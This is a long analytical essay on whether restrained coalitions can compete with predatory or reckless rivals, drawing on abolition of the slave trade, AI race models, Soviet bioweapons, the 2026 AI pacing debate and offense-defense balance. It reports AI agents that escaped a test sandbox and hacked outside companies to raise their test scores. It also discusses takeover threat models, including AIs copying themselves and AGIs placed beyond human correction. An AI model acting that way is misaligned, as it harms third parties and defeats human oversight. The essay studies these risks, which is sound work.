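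Brazil imported more enslaved Africans than any other country in the Americas. *African Slavery and the Reckoning of Brazil* (Lambais and Palma, 2025) reconstructs the wages of free unskilled workers in Salvador and Rio de Janeiro from 1574 to 1920. Wages began near the European average, fell as the slave trade grew, and briefly reached bare subsistence in the early nineteenth century. They recovered as the trade shrank.

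Lambais and Palma compared Brazil with a weighted mix of other places to estimate how much of the recovery came from restricting the slave trade. Wages rose by 28% after Britain and the United States banned their own slave trades in 1807, and by around 40% after each of Brazil's bans in 1831 and 1850. The 1831 result is a little surprising because slavers soon learned to ignore that law, although arrivals fell sharply at first.

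Their explanation is that employers get better at using whichever kind of labour they already use. While enslaved workers are cheap, an employer has little reason to buy machinery that would make free workers more productive. A ban raises the price of enslaved people, so employers hire more free workers and look for better ways to employ them. After the bans, for example, Brazilian ports and city transport began to mechanise.

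The Caribbean offers a similar comparison. When sugar prices fell by a third, Barbados kept growing sugar, which still made up 85% of its exports. In the Virgin Islands, hurricanes had destroyed the plantations, and low prices made rebuilding unprofitable. *The Rents From Trade and Coercive Institutions* (2024) finds that wages in the Virgin Islands rose about 2.7-fold relative to Barbados in 20 years, even though the islands had lost their sugar industry. The planters had used their power to keep wages down, and they lost that power when they lost their plantations.

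The British and Brazilian results are compatible if it mattered where the slaves were held. Britain received profits from slavery but ran its home economy on free labour. A Lancashire mill owner with sugar money still had to hire workers and buy machines, whereas an employer in Rio could buy another slave. Brazil's slave traders also made fortunes, but their country ended up with low wages and backward technology. A predatory power may therefore do best when it keeps the coercion far from home, where its own citizens can also ignore it more easily.

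### What Britain gave up

At the start of the nineteenth century, Britain had the most to lose from ending the slave trade. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape (1999) report in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* that British ships carried 52% of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805. British colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar in 1805–06, and both shares were rising. Parliament nevertheless banned the trade in 1807. In 1833 it voted to free the slaves in Britain's colonies, and Britain then spent decades trying to stop other countries' slave trading.

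In the 35 years after the ban, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly 25%, while production in competing slave economies, such as Cuba and Brazil, rose by more than 210%. If Britain's colonies began with 55% of total production, these changes would have reduced their share to about 23%. If their competitors' production had stayed constant, their share would have fallen only to 48%. Most of the decline in share therefore came from competitors' growth, though rising demand would have caused some of that growth even without the ban. By 1850, Britain's share was 15%.

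Kaufmann and Pape estimate the cost to Britain from 1808 to 1867 as follows.

| Source of loss | Share of national income per year |
|---|---|
| Slave trade, including supplies to traders | 0.55% |
| Reduced exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Higher sugar prices | 0.24% |
| Shipping of sugar | 0.23% |
| Reduced exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Compensation to slaveholders | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
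| Diplomacy, courts and naval patrols | 0.05% |
| Total as published | 1.78% |

The rows add up to 1.95%. The published total fits if lost exports to West Africa are left out, perhaps because they overlap with supplies to slave traders. With either total, sixty years of losses come to more than a year of national income. The estimate also depends on what the same ships, money and workers earned after they left the trade, which is hard to know.

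Stopping other countries' slave trading cost Britain much less than ending its own. Diplomacy, courts and patrols made up less than 3% of the total cost, and most of the rest was business Britain gave up or higher sugar prices. A coalition's costs could likewise come mostly from its own refusal to take part, and enforcement could add relatively little.

Parliament paid slaveholders £20 million in compensation, about 5% of GDP according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), and paid the slaves nothing. The government borrowed so much of the money that repaying the debt took until 2015.

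About 5,000 Britons also died in the campaign, mostly from disease. The Maritime Executive's *Enforcing the Rule of Law* puts the deaths among sailors of the West African patrol at about 1,600. The larger figure includes soldiers, officials and crews elsewhere. Britain also risked its security by searching foreign ships, which helped cause a war scare with the United States in 1841 and damaged relations with France. Kaufmann and Pape argue that the quarrel with France pushed Britain towards Russia, which then misjudged how Britain would respond to the crisis that led to the Crimean War. Their argument depends on a long series of causes, and the last step is probably the weakest.

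### Why it took sixty years

British abolitionists expected other countries to follow Britain quickly in ending the slave trade. By 1826, the United States, France, Spain, Portugal and Brazil had all agreed in principle to end it, but none had accepted effective treaty terms. Britain had the world's strongest navy, but the law of the sea generally forbade it to search another country's merchant ships in peacetime. Slavers could therefore avoid searches by flying a foreign flag, and when one country signed a useful treaty, they switched to another's flag. From 1811 to 1850 they shipped an average of 525,000 people per decade, compared with 771,000 in the 1790s.

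Britain wanted each treaty to include a mutual right to search ships, joint courts to try the crews, and permission to seize any ship plainly fitted out for slaving, even if it had no captives aboard. Spain accepted such terms in 1835. Parliament authorised searches of Portuguese ships without Portugal's consent in 1839, and Portugal signed a satisfactory treaty in 1842. France had accepted mutual search in 1831, but French anger at the searches forced Britain to suspend the agreement in 1845.

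The Royal Navy's patrols against slavers grew from fewer than ten ships before 1835 to about thirty after 1844. At their peak, they used over 14% of the navy's fleet, according to research by Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan that Marginal Revolution summarises. The navy captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, but slavers shipped roughly 14 times as many people between 1811 and 1850. Gwee and Tan conclude that the patrols had a modest effect at best.

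Britain undermined its own naval campaign against the slave trade in 1846, when it stopped taxing foreign sugar more heavily than sugar from its colonies. *The Price and Welfare Consequences of the British Sugar Act of 1846* (2025) finds that British consumers gained considerably from increased trade with the slave economies. Planters in Cuba and Brazil bought more slaves to meet the demand, and by the late 1840s slave exports from West Africa exceeded 78,000 a year, close to their highest level ever.

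Brazil stopped importing slaves only after Britain used force on its coast. In June 1850, British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships. Brazil, which had gained much cheap labour from the trade, could not keep them out, and within months it passed an effective law against slave imports. Cuba held out until 1867, partly because Britain feared that pressing harder would provoke the United States into seizing the island. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80% of the Atlantic slave trade. Most of that effect came from making governments close their markets, so the estimate is consistent with the patrols' modest results.

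### Mixed motives and gunboats

One objection to calling this a moral sacrifice is that Britain wanted control of the seas, as French and American observers argued at the time. Robin Blackburn writes in *Gunboat Abolitionism* that Britain bullied Spain and Brazil into their treaties. Blackburn adds that in 1807 British leaders knew the US Congress would probably end slave imports the next year, and did not want the Americans to get the moral credit.

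Kaufmann and Pape looked for material gains to Britain and found hardly any. The naval bases in West Africa were thousands of miles from Britain's important sea routes, and the hoped-for trade in other African goods did not develop. West Indian planters did want Britain to cut off their competitors' supply of slaves, but by the late 1830s they had no political influence. Gwee and Tan found that ideology best explained who supported the patrols in votes on whether to end them.

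Many abolitionists were Protestants outside the Church of England who opposed slavery less out of concern for strangers than because they saw it as part of a corruption that ran through English society and feared that God would punish the nation for it. They never had a majority, but after 1832 they made up about 21% of voters and could decide elections between two closely matched parties. Governments that cared less about slavery found it safest to go along with them. A coalition's expensive moral policy may therefore depend on a minority of its members and end when the parties realign.

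The objection about coercion is harder to answer. Britain violated Brazil's sovereignty, and persuasion alone probably would not have ended the slave trade there by 1850. According to *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021), the treaties became one of the first international systems meant to enforce a humanitarian rule, by military force if necessary. Later governments could invoke the same principle for worse purposes. This case doesn't settle the larger question of when a majority may use force to stop a predator, but the people Britain coerced here were mostly protecting the slave trade.

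The campaign also failed many of the people it rescued. The navy handed some to the Spanish or Brazilian authorities, who, in Blackburn's account, treated them as state property with a status little better than that of slaves. Others had to serve apprenticeships in British colonies. In 1840 Britain sent an abolitionist consul to Havana to press for illegally imported slaves to be registered and freed. After a slave revolt in 1844, the Cuban authorities violently suppressed free Black people, and an 1845 law forbade searching plantations for illegally imported slaves.

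### Whom the slavers left alone

Slavers treated Africans differently depending on whether they could disrupt the slave trade. The Royal African Company, which held England's monopoly on the trade in the late seventeenth century, gave cloth and money to African chiefs whose territory allowed them to stop or redirect the caravans. In some years these payments exceeded 12% of the company's gross income, according to the University of Warwick's *How England’s political revolution empowered African leaders in the slave trade*. The captives had no such power, and the rulers closest to them often profited from their sale.

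Protecting one group from enslavement could shift the demand to another. In early Brazil, the Portuguese Crown and the Jesuits tried to stop colonists from enslaving native people, partly to reduce the risk of revolts. Epidemics were also killing many native people. Lambais and Palma describe how the colonists turned instead to enslaved Africans, whom the Crown and the Jesuits did not protect in the same way.

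Protection could also end at the colony's border. In December 1844, Tom Peters, William Mering and John Sharp told a magistrate in Sierra Leone that slavers had recently captured and sold them for the second time. Richards's *The Adjudication of Slave Ship Captures, Coercive Intervention, and Value Exchange* explains that the navy had freed all three from slave ships years earlier and settled them in the colony. Peters and Mering had since travelled outside the colony.

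British patrols could not guard thousands of miles of coast. Closing the markets protected people whom the patrols could not reach, because captives were worth much less to slavers when nobody could sell them across the Atlantic. Once Brazil and Cuba had stopped importing slaves, no large plantation economy in the Americas could expand by buying captives from Africa, and Britain no longer lost ground by refusing to do so. But planters kept the people they already held in slavery until 1886 in Cuba and 1888 in Brazil. The British West Indies never recovered their old share of the sugar market.

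## Does the less careful side win a race for a dangerous technology?

The rivals described so far gain by harming people on purpose. A reckless rival may not want to harm anyone, but it uses methods too dangerous for a careful coalition to copy, which is why Christiano put recklessness on his list of failures.

He thought the problem was fairly minor because destroying the world on purpose is easier than destroying it by accident. If a careless user of some technology could ruin everything, a malicious user could presumably do so with less effort. Threats would then be the bigger worry, and a world protected against deliberate attacks would have little to fear from accidents.

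### Are accidents the smaller danger?

Christiano is probably right about any single actor with a given set of tools. But the total danger also depends on how many actors of each kind there are. Suppose 1,000 organisations master a dangerous technology. One of them wants to cause a disaster and has a 50% chance of succeeding. Another 100 cut corners, and each has a 2% chance of causing a disaster by mistake. On average, this would produce 0.5 deliberate disasters and 2 accidental ones. These figures are invented, but very few people want to destroy the world, and many will accept a small risk of destroying it in return for money or security.

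Defenders also have less time to prepare for some accidents than for misuse. They can study an existing technology and plan for its misuse, but an accident with a new one may happen in the developer's laboratory before anyone else has seen the technology.

With AI, the distinction becomes unclear. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's accident exposed the companies to a determined attacker. Christiano would probably count this as a failure of alignment, which he considers more important than recklessness. The two are hard to separate in practice because a reckless developer builds a powerful system before knowing how it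 will behave.

How much a rival gains from recklessness depends on who suffers when something goes wrong. Suppose a rival's methods let it grow 5% a year faster than the coalition but carry a 5% annual risk of ruining it. It has a 36% chance of surviving for 20 years, and if it does, its size relative to the coalition's will have grown by a factor of 2.65. On average it gains nothing (0.36 × 2.65 is about 0.95). A coalition facing many such rivals should still expect a few large survivors. If each disaster ruined everyone instead, even one such rival would reduce the coalition's own chance of surviving to 36%, however careful the coalition was.

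### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. Its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that harms everyone.

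Suppose a careful team has a capability of 0.8 and a reckless team has 0.5. The reckless team takes no precautions, so it scores 0.5. The careful team can choose a safety level just under 0.3 and still win, but with about a 70% chance of disaster. With full safety, it would score 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 and lose to a team that is certain to cause a disaster. To win with a safety level of 0.9, it would need a capability above 1.4.

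The reckless team in this example is racing for something that is sure to ruin it, but the teams in the paper are more sensible. Each values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. Enmity runs from 0, when a team does not mind who wins, to 1, when another team's success is as bad as a disaster (as it is for player B in Dai's button game).

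If both teams know these capabilities and enmity is 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.6. To overtake it, the other team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3, which would give it slightly less than a 30% chance of a success worth 1. If it stays behind, it has a 60% chance of a rival's success worth 0.5, for an expected value of 0.3, so it has no reason to overtake. In general, the leader can maintain safety equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so halving the enmity raises safety as much as doubling the lead.

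The paper's formulas also give the overall risk of disaster when capabilities are random. The table assumes each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

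More teams and more enmity between them make a disaster more likely here. More surprisingly, so does teams' knowledge of their own and their rivals' capabilities. A team has a reason to gamble if it knows it is weak, and a leader has a reason to cut its precautions if it knows a rival is close. Teams without this knowledge lack these incentives.

Extra teams can make the race safer rather than more dangerous when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

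In all three cases, the most capable team wins. When teams know only their own capability, the winner is also the most careful, because more capable teams can take more precautions and still be competitive. The model therefore does not support the idea that the less careful side wins, though in it competition does make the winner less careful than it would otherwise be.

This result depends on every team having the same values. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. But even such a team cannot take fewer than zero precautions. A leader that knows the size of its lead can always give up almost all of it for safety and still win, as the careful team did with its lead of 0.3. This strategy fails if the leader gives up more than its lead or overestimates how large the lead is.

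### When safety helps a team win

Critics have questioned the assumption that every precaution slows a team down. In the LessWrong discussion *ai arms race*, a commenter argues that developers will have to be safe in at least some respects to be effective in the real world. If safety work improved performance enough to offset half of the slowdown it caused, a team with a lead of 0.3 could put 0.6 into safety, instead of 0.3, before using up its lead.

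Some evidence suggests that carelessness can slow a company down. Axios reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the July breach forced the company to pause its model training. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of its competitor Anthropic, makes a broader argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that many people join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies take more interest in the practice once a few people have done so, which he calls a "race to the top".

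In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes this effect but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He also considers Anthropic's own standards far too low. The race to the top works best for the company in the lead, so Anthropic has a reason to build stronger models quickly, which pushes its competitors to do the same. Amodei acknowledges the tension.

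The objection is strongest for precautions that customers and employees can see, such as training a model to follow instructions, because a model that ignores them is hard to sell. But a precaution that cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1% makes no visible difference on most days, so a company earns little from it.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The model also assumes that whoever finishes first gets a decisive prize. But the Soviet Union got no such prize from the two decades it spent on a dangerous technology that its main opponent had given up.

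President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969. The United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years and kept only defensive research. Nixon gave up less than it might seem, because he expected nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. Officials also doubted that the weapons had much military use, and some scientists warned that American research was showing poorer countries how to kill large numbers of people cheaply.

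In 1972, the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans countries from developing, producing or storing such weapons but does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its own programme, partly through Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially did civilian work. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, said the whole programme had employed more than 60,000 people.

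Some Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued that US intelligence had encouraged this belief by feeding Moscow false reports of a secret American programme. If he was right, the deception gave the Soviet Union a reason to continue its own programme.

The programme gave the Soviet Union another way to kill millions, but the country already had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. Secrecy also prevented it from using the weapons for deterrence or extortion, since a government cannot threaten anyone with something it denies having. Downes and Glaser's argument that surprise weapons give the most leverage applies only once the owner reveals them. The weapons might have given the Soviet Union an advantage in a major war, but none took place. Historians still know little about how Soviet commanders planned to use them.

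The harm was more tangible. On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk, a city of over a million people in the Urals. At least 66 people died, and officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1992, President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief when the leak happened, admitted that the military was responsible. Investigators led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson later showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the facility; the wind had carried the spores away from most of the city.

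Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so the outbreak ended on its own. The programme also worked on contagious diseases. In 1971, ten people caught smallpox in and around Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea, and three died. A Soviet general later blamed a weapons test on an island in the sea, although other experts dispute this.

No one has shown that the Soviet Union used biological weapons against an enemy during the Cold War, and as far as anyone knows, its programme killed people only by accident. The commanders at Sverdlovsk did not want to kill the people who lived next door. This illustrates why counting the malicious actors is not enough, though it doesn't refute Christiano, who was comparing ways of destroying the whole world.

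The biological weapons programme did not change the outcome of the Cold War because it could not have solved the problems that brought the Soviet Union down. The economy was stagnating, Mikhail Gorbachev chose not to keep Eastern Europe by force in 1989, and the Soviet republics broke away two years later. The programme used little money and few scientists compared with the rest of the Soviet military effort, so it probably did not cause the collapse either.

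The United States could refuse to copy the Soviet programme because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A country without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally would have taken a greater risk by disarming. The case is also less reassuring about how quickly cheating would be detected. American officials raised suspicions about Sverdlovsk in 1980, but Western governments did not learn the programme's true scale until 1989, when the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. By then, the Soviet Union had been violating the treaty for well over a decade.

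### The dispute over pacing AI

Many AI developers think they are in a race more like the one in the model. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter about AI that automates AI research. The signatories, who include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, warn that AI could improve faster than people can understand or control it, and that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing this work, but they do not ask anyone to slow down immediately.

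Axios compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be safer if all slowed down, but a company that slows down alone may lose. As in other arms races, all the competitors have a reason to accept an enforceable agreement. After Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. A developer that would keep racing even if everyone else stopped would have no reason to sign.

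Opponents of a slowdown expect China to be that developer. The day after Amodei's call, President Trump said that the United States was leading and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He accepted that some regulation was necessary but said that winning would itself help with the risks. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, had warned in June that the United States led by only six to nine months and could lose that lead through overregulation (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). Sacks also thinks the fears are exaggerated and told CBS News that they were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

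If Sacks is right that the danger is small, there is little reason to slow down. But the argument about China works only against slowing down too much, because a leader can use part of its lead for safety and still stay ahead. The argument can also reinforce itself. If each government believes that losing would be as bad as a catastrophe, enmity in the model rises to 1, and the leader has the least room for safety.

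In November, Amodei proposed a law that would make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly stronger model to improve the next generation. A government agency could extend the wait. He wants to prevent AI systems from building their own successors, one after another, without people understanding what is happening. He opposes a complete pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

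Anthropic itself will wait only 14 days, as an experiment. It has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as calling this delay "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would halve a three-month lead over a competitor.

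This explains why Amodei wants a law. If every American company has to wait, none of them falls behind the others, and the only lead at risk is the country's lead over China. Mowshowitz agrees with him that this lead is large enough for reasonable precautions, and that the United States has other ways to hold China back. Amodei supports export controls, for example.

### What a few months can pay for

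The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). This assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay these by about two weeks and four weeks respectively if it continued throughout this period. All these estimates are very uncertain.

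On Sacks's figures, the United States would still be ahead after the longer wait. Even if China did not slow down, a two-month delay would leave a lead of four to seven months when AI research became fully automated, and one to five and a half months at the later milestone. The delay might shrink the lead by less than two months, because a developer that trains on American models' answers would have to wait longer for new material if those models came out later. But the six-to-nine-month figure dates from June, and at the lower end a small error could eliminate the remaining lead.

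Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay will hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. That makes it an inefficient way to slow AI down, but Amodei had other reasons for it. Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Better security may also protect the lead itself, since a rival that steals a finished model catches up at once.

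A lead of some months can therefore give enough time for work that people already know how to do, such as closing security holes, testing a model for longer, or letting outside evaluators check it, but not for solving a research problem that may take years. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that many years are necessary. Both periods are longer than the lead Sacks describes, so the United States could not gain that much time by slowing down unilaterally.

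Getting that much time would require China to slow down too. Amodei wants to seek an agreement with China while keeping export controls. Lifland and his colleagues would first pause American AI research to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, they would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race. But every month of unsuccessful talks would reduce the American lead, and the Biological Weapons Convention shows how badly an agreement can fail when nobody can check compliance.

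A month's delay also matters more when progress is faster. If AI capabilities double every year, a developer that is two months behind has 89% of the leader's capability. If they double every two months, it has 50%. A delay would therefore set a developer back least before AI research speeds up much further. But Amodei thinks that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. On his view, extra time for safety research is most useful once models are already powerful, which is also when a delay sets a developer back most.

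## Can defence make up for weapons the coalition will not use?

A coalition that refuses to use a weapon can still try to make the weapon useless to its rival. Whether it can afford to depends on the offense-defense balance, expressed here as a cost ratio, which is the defender's cost of stopping an attack divided by the attacker's cost of making it. At a ratio of 3, the coalition must spend $3 to stop an attack that costs its rival $1.

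Suppose the coalition has 99% of all resources and puts 5% of its share into defence, while the rival puts its whole 1% into attack. The coalition is then using 4.95 times as much as the rival, so it can hold as long as defending takes less than about five times the resources that attacking does. If defending took 20 times as much, the coalition would have to use about a fifth of everything it has.

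That is a heavy burden, but the rival in this example has nothing left to invest. If the rival spends only a tenth of its resources on attack, then at a ratio of 20 the coalition spends about 2% of its own on defence. The coalition has 98% of its resources left for growth and the rival has 90%, so the coalition's lead grows. The two sides would spend equal shares of their resources at a ratio of 99, or at a ratio of only 9 if the coalition had 90% of total resources and the rival 10%.

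These calculations assume that one defence protects everyone. If the rival can choose among ten targets that each need their own defence, the ratio is ten times as high.

### How the ratio changes as both sides spend more

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that even if $3 million of attack just overcomes $1 million of defence, $6 million need not overcome $2 million. For example, a wall along half a border is nearly worthless because an invader can walk around it, but doubling the spending closes the gap and makes the wall far more than twice as useful.

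Their model of software is similar. A program contains a fixed number of security flaws, and attackers and defenders both search for them. The attacker benefits only from "zero days", flaws the defender has not found. If a program has ten flaws and both sides search equally hard, the results are as follows.

| Flaws each side finds | Average number of zero days the attacker gets |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
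| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

When both sides search only a little for flaws, they mostly find different ones, so extra effort by both helps the attacker. When both search a lot, the defender has found nearly every flaw the attacker finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. They find the same pattern in ground invasions, where an attacker can break through at a weak point until the defender has enough troops to hold the whole front.

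The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search and that each side's discoveries are unrelated to the other's. If both sides use similar AI tools, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which helps the defender. The model also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, but in practice someone has to fix it. If the defender finds eight flaws but fixes only two, an attacker that also finds eight will have 6.4 usable flaws on average, instead of the 1.6 it would have if the defender fixed all eight.

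More spending on both sides does not help the defender in every kind of conflict. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping a missile, then on average one missile gets through when ten interceptors face ten missiles, and ten get through when a hundred face a hundred. The defender gains only if it can eventually cover every route of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that interceptors could do this, because they would get in each other's way, but think swarms of drones might.

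A coalition that is much richer than its rival has less to fear from this, because it can afford more interceptors. With two interceptors for each of the hundred missiles, an average of one missile gets through per attack. With three, the average falls to one missile in every ten attacks.

### Whether the balance changes much

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok has argued that the offense-defense balance rarely changes. Weapons have changed greatly over the centuries, yet the share of people who die in wars shows no clear long-run trend. He suggests this is because attackers also have to defend themselves. A state that invents a powerful weapon expects others to copy it, so it has a reason to look for a defence too. *A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance* compares fears of a massive upset in the balance to failed predictions that the world would soon run out of oil. High oil prices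 gave people a reason to find more oil, and successful attacks likewise give them a reason to improve their defences.

*Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* points out that war deaths are a poor measure of the balance between offence and defence. The First World War killed millions partly because defence was so strong that neither side could win quickly. The paper also argues that an attacker may need only a temporary advantage. States have often conquered or wiped out other societies, and the victims gained nothing if the conqueror later lost its advantage. An attacker can use a temporary advantage to gain a lasting one, much as a fraud can win power before anyone exposes it.

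According to the reply, the worst wars have also become deadlier since 1600. A commenter offered a less alarming explanation, that modern wars involve more of the world at once. The English Civil War killed a larger share of England's population than the world wars killed of the world's population, but it added little to the global death toll.

In 2026 the blog The Course Correct made the more basic criticism that there is no single offense-defense balance, because the cost ratio depends on the attacker, the target and the aim. In its example, a mountainous country can keep half its territory by spending a third as much as the invader, but must match the invader's spending to keep all of it. If one attack becomes harder, the invader may just try another.

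Defences can also remove a rival's reason for restraint. In the same essay, a country builds impenetrable walls to stop an invasion. A third country has secretly kept biological weapons but never used them, for fear that the disease would spread back to its own people. The walls would prevent that spread, so the third country can now attack. The example is rather contrived, since few walls stop a contagious disease. Still, the coalition should ask what else a defence makes easier before paying for it.

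Partial improvements in defence may even make matters worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few weapons are then enough to deter attack. They do worst when attackers have a moderate advantage, because deterrence then requires huge armies and any war is large. A strong advantage for attackers makes war more likely but also shorter and less destructive. This is little comfort to a coalition facing a weapon that kills everyone, since a short war could then be the worst kind.

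### What people need and machines do not

Tabarrok's argument that attackers must also defend themselves works best when both sides are human. A human rival that releases a plague has to protect its own people from it, but a machine rival does not, as Christiano points out in discussing human fragility. The coalition still has to protect people's air, food and health all at once. An AI can also guard against loss by keeping copies of itself in many places, which people cannot do.

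Machines depend on infrastructure too, as Christiano noted, and only a few factories make the most advanced chips. As long as people run the factories and power stations, a rival that killed everyone would soon stop working. This protection weakens as robots take over the work. The danger is greatest for a coalition that automates its whole economy before it can protect its people.

Protecting people is expensive, but perhaps less so than it sounds. Switzerland has about nine million places in bomb shelters, roughly one for each resident. Even at 3,000 francs a place, they would cost 27 billion francs, or about 3% of what the country produces in a year. Most of the shelters could protect people from blast and fallout for days or weeks. Surviving months of poisoned air or plague would take far more equipment, and some people would still have to go outside to keep the water and electricity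 running.

Food stocks show that time can be a tighter limit than money. Feeding eight billion people for a year takes about 1.8 billion tonnes of grain. At $300 a tonne, that would cost $540 billion, around 0.5% of the world's annual economic output, plus storage. But the grain needed is more than half of a year's harvest. If the world set aside 5% of each harvest, building the stock would take about 12 years.

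Such defences would also strengthen the coalition's bargaining position, even if nobody ever attacked. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* argues that the odds in a conflict between people and AI are not fixed, and that making the world more resilient might be easier than solving alignment.

### Byrnes's case against relying on good AI

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, is more pessimistic. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the mental work people can. Byrnes argues that even powerful, well-behaved AGIs would often fail to stop bad ones. Attacking may be easier than defending, people may not trust their AGIs enough to let them act, and the defenders may lack resources. In an earlier post, which Max Ra quotes in a comment, Byrnes listed things only bad AGIs would do, such as stealing, lying and starting pandemics.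 Bad AGIs would also avoid the trouble of getting many people to agree.

He doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would be enough. The other options he sees are drastic: preventing anyone from building AGI, building a massive defence system, or handing the defence to friendly AGIs that people could not correct or shut down. The last option would require the coalition to give up the control it is trying to keep.

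Some of these handicaps are easier to reduce than others. People can let an AI act quickly without trusting it with everything, by authorising it in advance to install updates or disconnect an infected computer and accepting some false alarms. The coalition also starts with more resources, which matters most unless the cost ratio is very high.

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* adds that the law would restrict a defensive AI but not its opponent. A private security company's AI could protect its clients' computers but not enter someone else's, and a police AI would have to wait for a crime and stay within its country's borders. However, a lawful defender can openly use money, staff, public trust and help from the authorities. A coalition that writes the laws can also change many of them without breaking its moral rules. A limit on searching computers without a warrant is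 easier to adjust than a rule against mass killing, although emergency powers carry their own dangers.

Coordination is harder to fix. The nine groups in Taylor's theorem can copy the rival without consulting one another, but they would have to coordinate their defence, because a disease that enters through the least protected member can spread to all the others.

The same post argues that if an attacker can win in any one area that is sufficient for takeover, strength everywhere else is useless. It recommends several imperfect layers of defence. Three layers that each stop 80% of attacks would together let through 0.8%, if they fail independently. But a rival that can make a hundred separate attempts would still have a 55% chance of getting through at least once. A clever attacker will also look for one method that defeats all three layers. So layers help most when each attempt uses up some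 of the attacker's resources or gives the defender a chance to catch it.

*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* raises a further objection, which is that vicious people may order their AIs to attack first while better people hope for peace. A coalition that will not strike first has to survive the opening attack, so it needs to keep its backups far apart and out of the rival's reach. Nobody knows how good these defences would have to be, because nobody has measured the cost ratio for the attacks Byrnes describes.

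### Software in 2026

Software offers a partial test, because AI has suddenly made security flaws much easier to find. Language models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test of this skill, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

In April 2026, Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start by offering a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* puts Anthropic's contribution at up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source groups.

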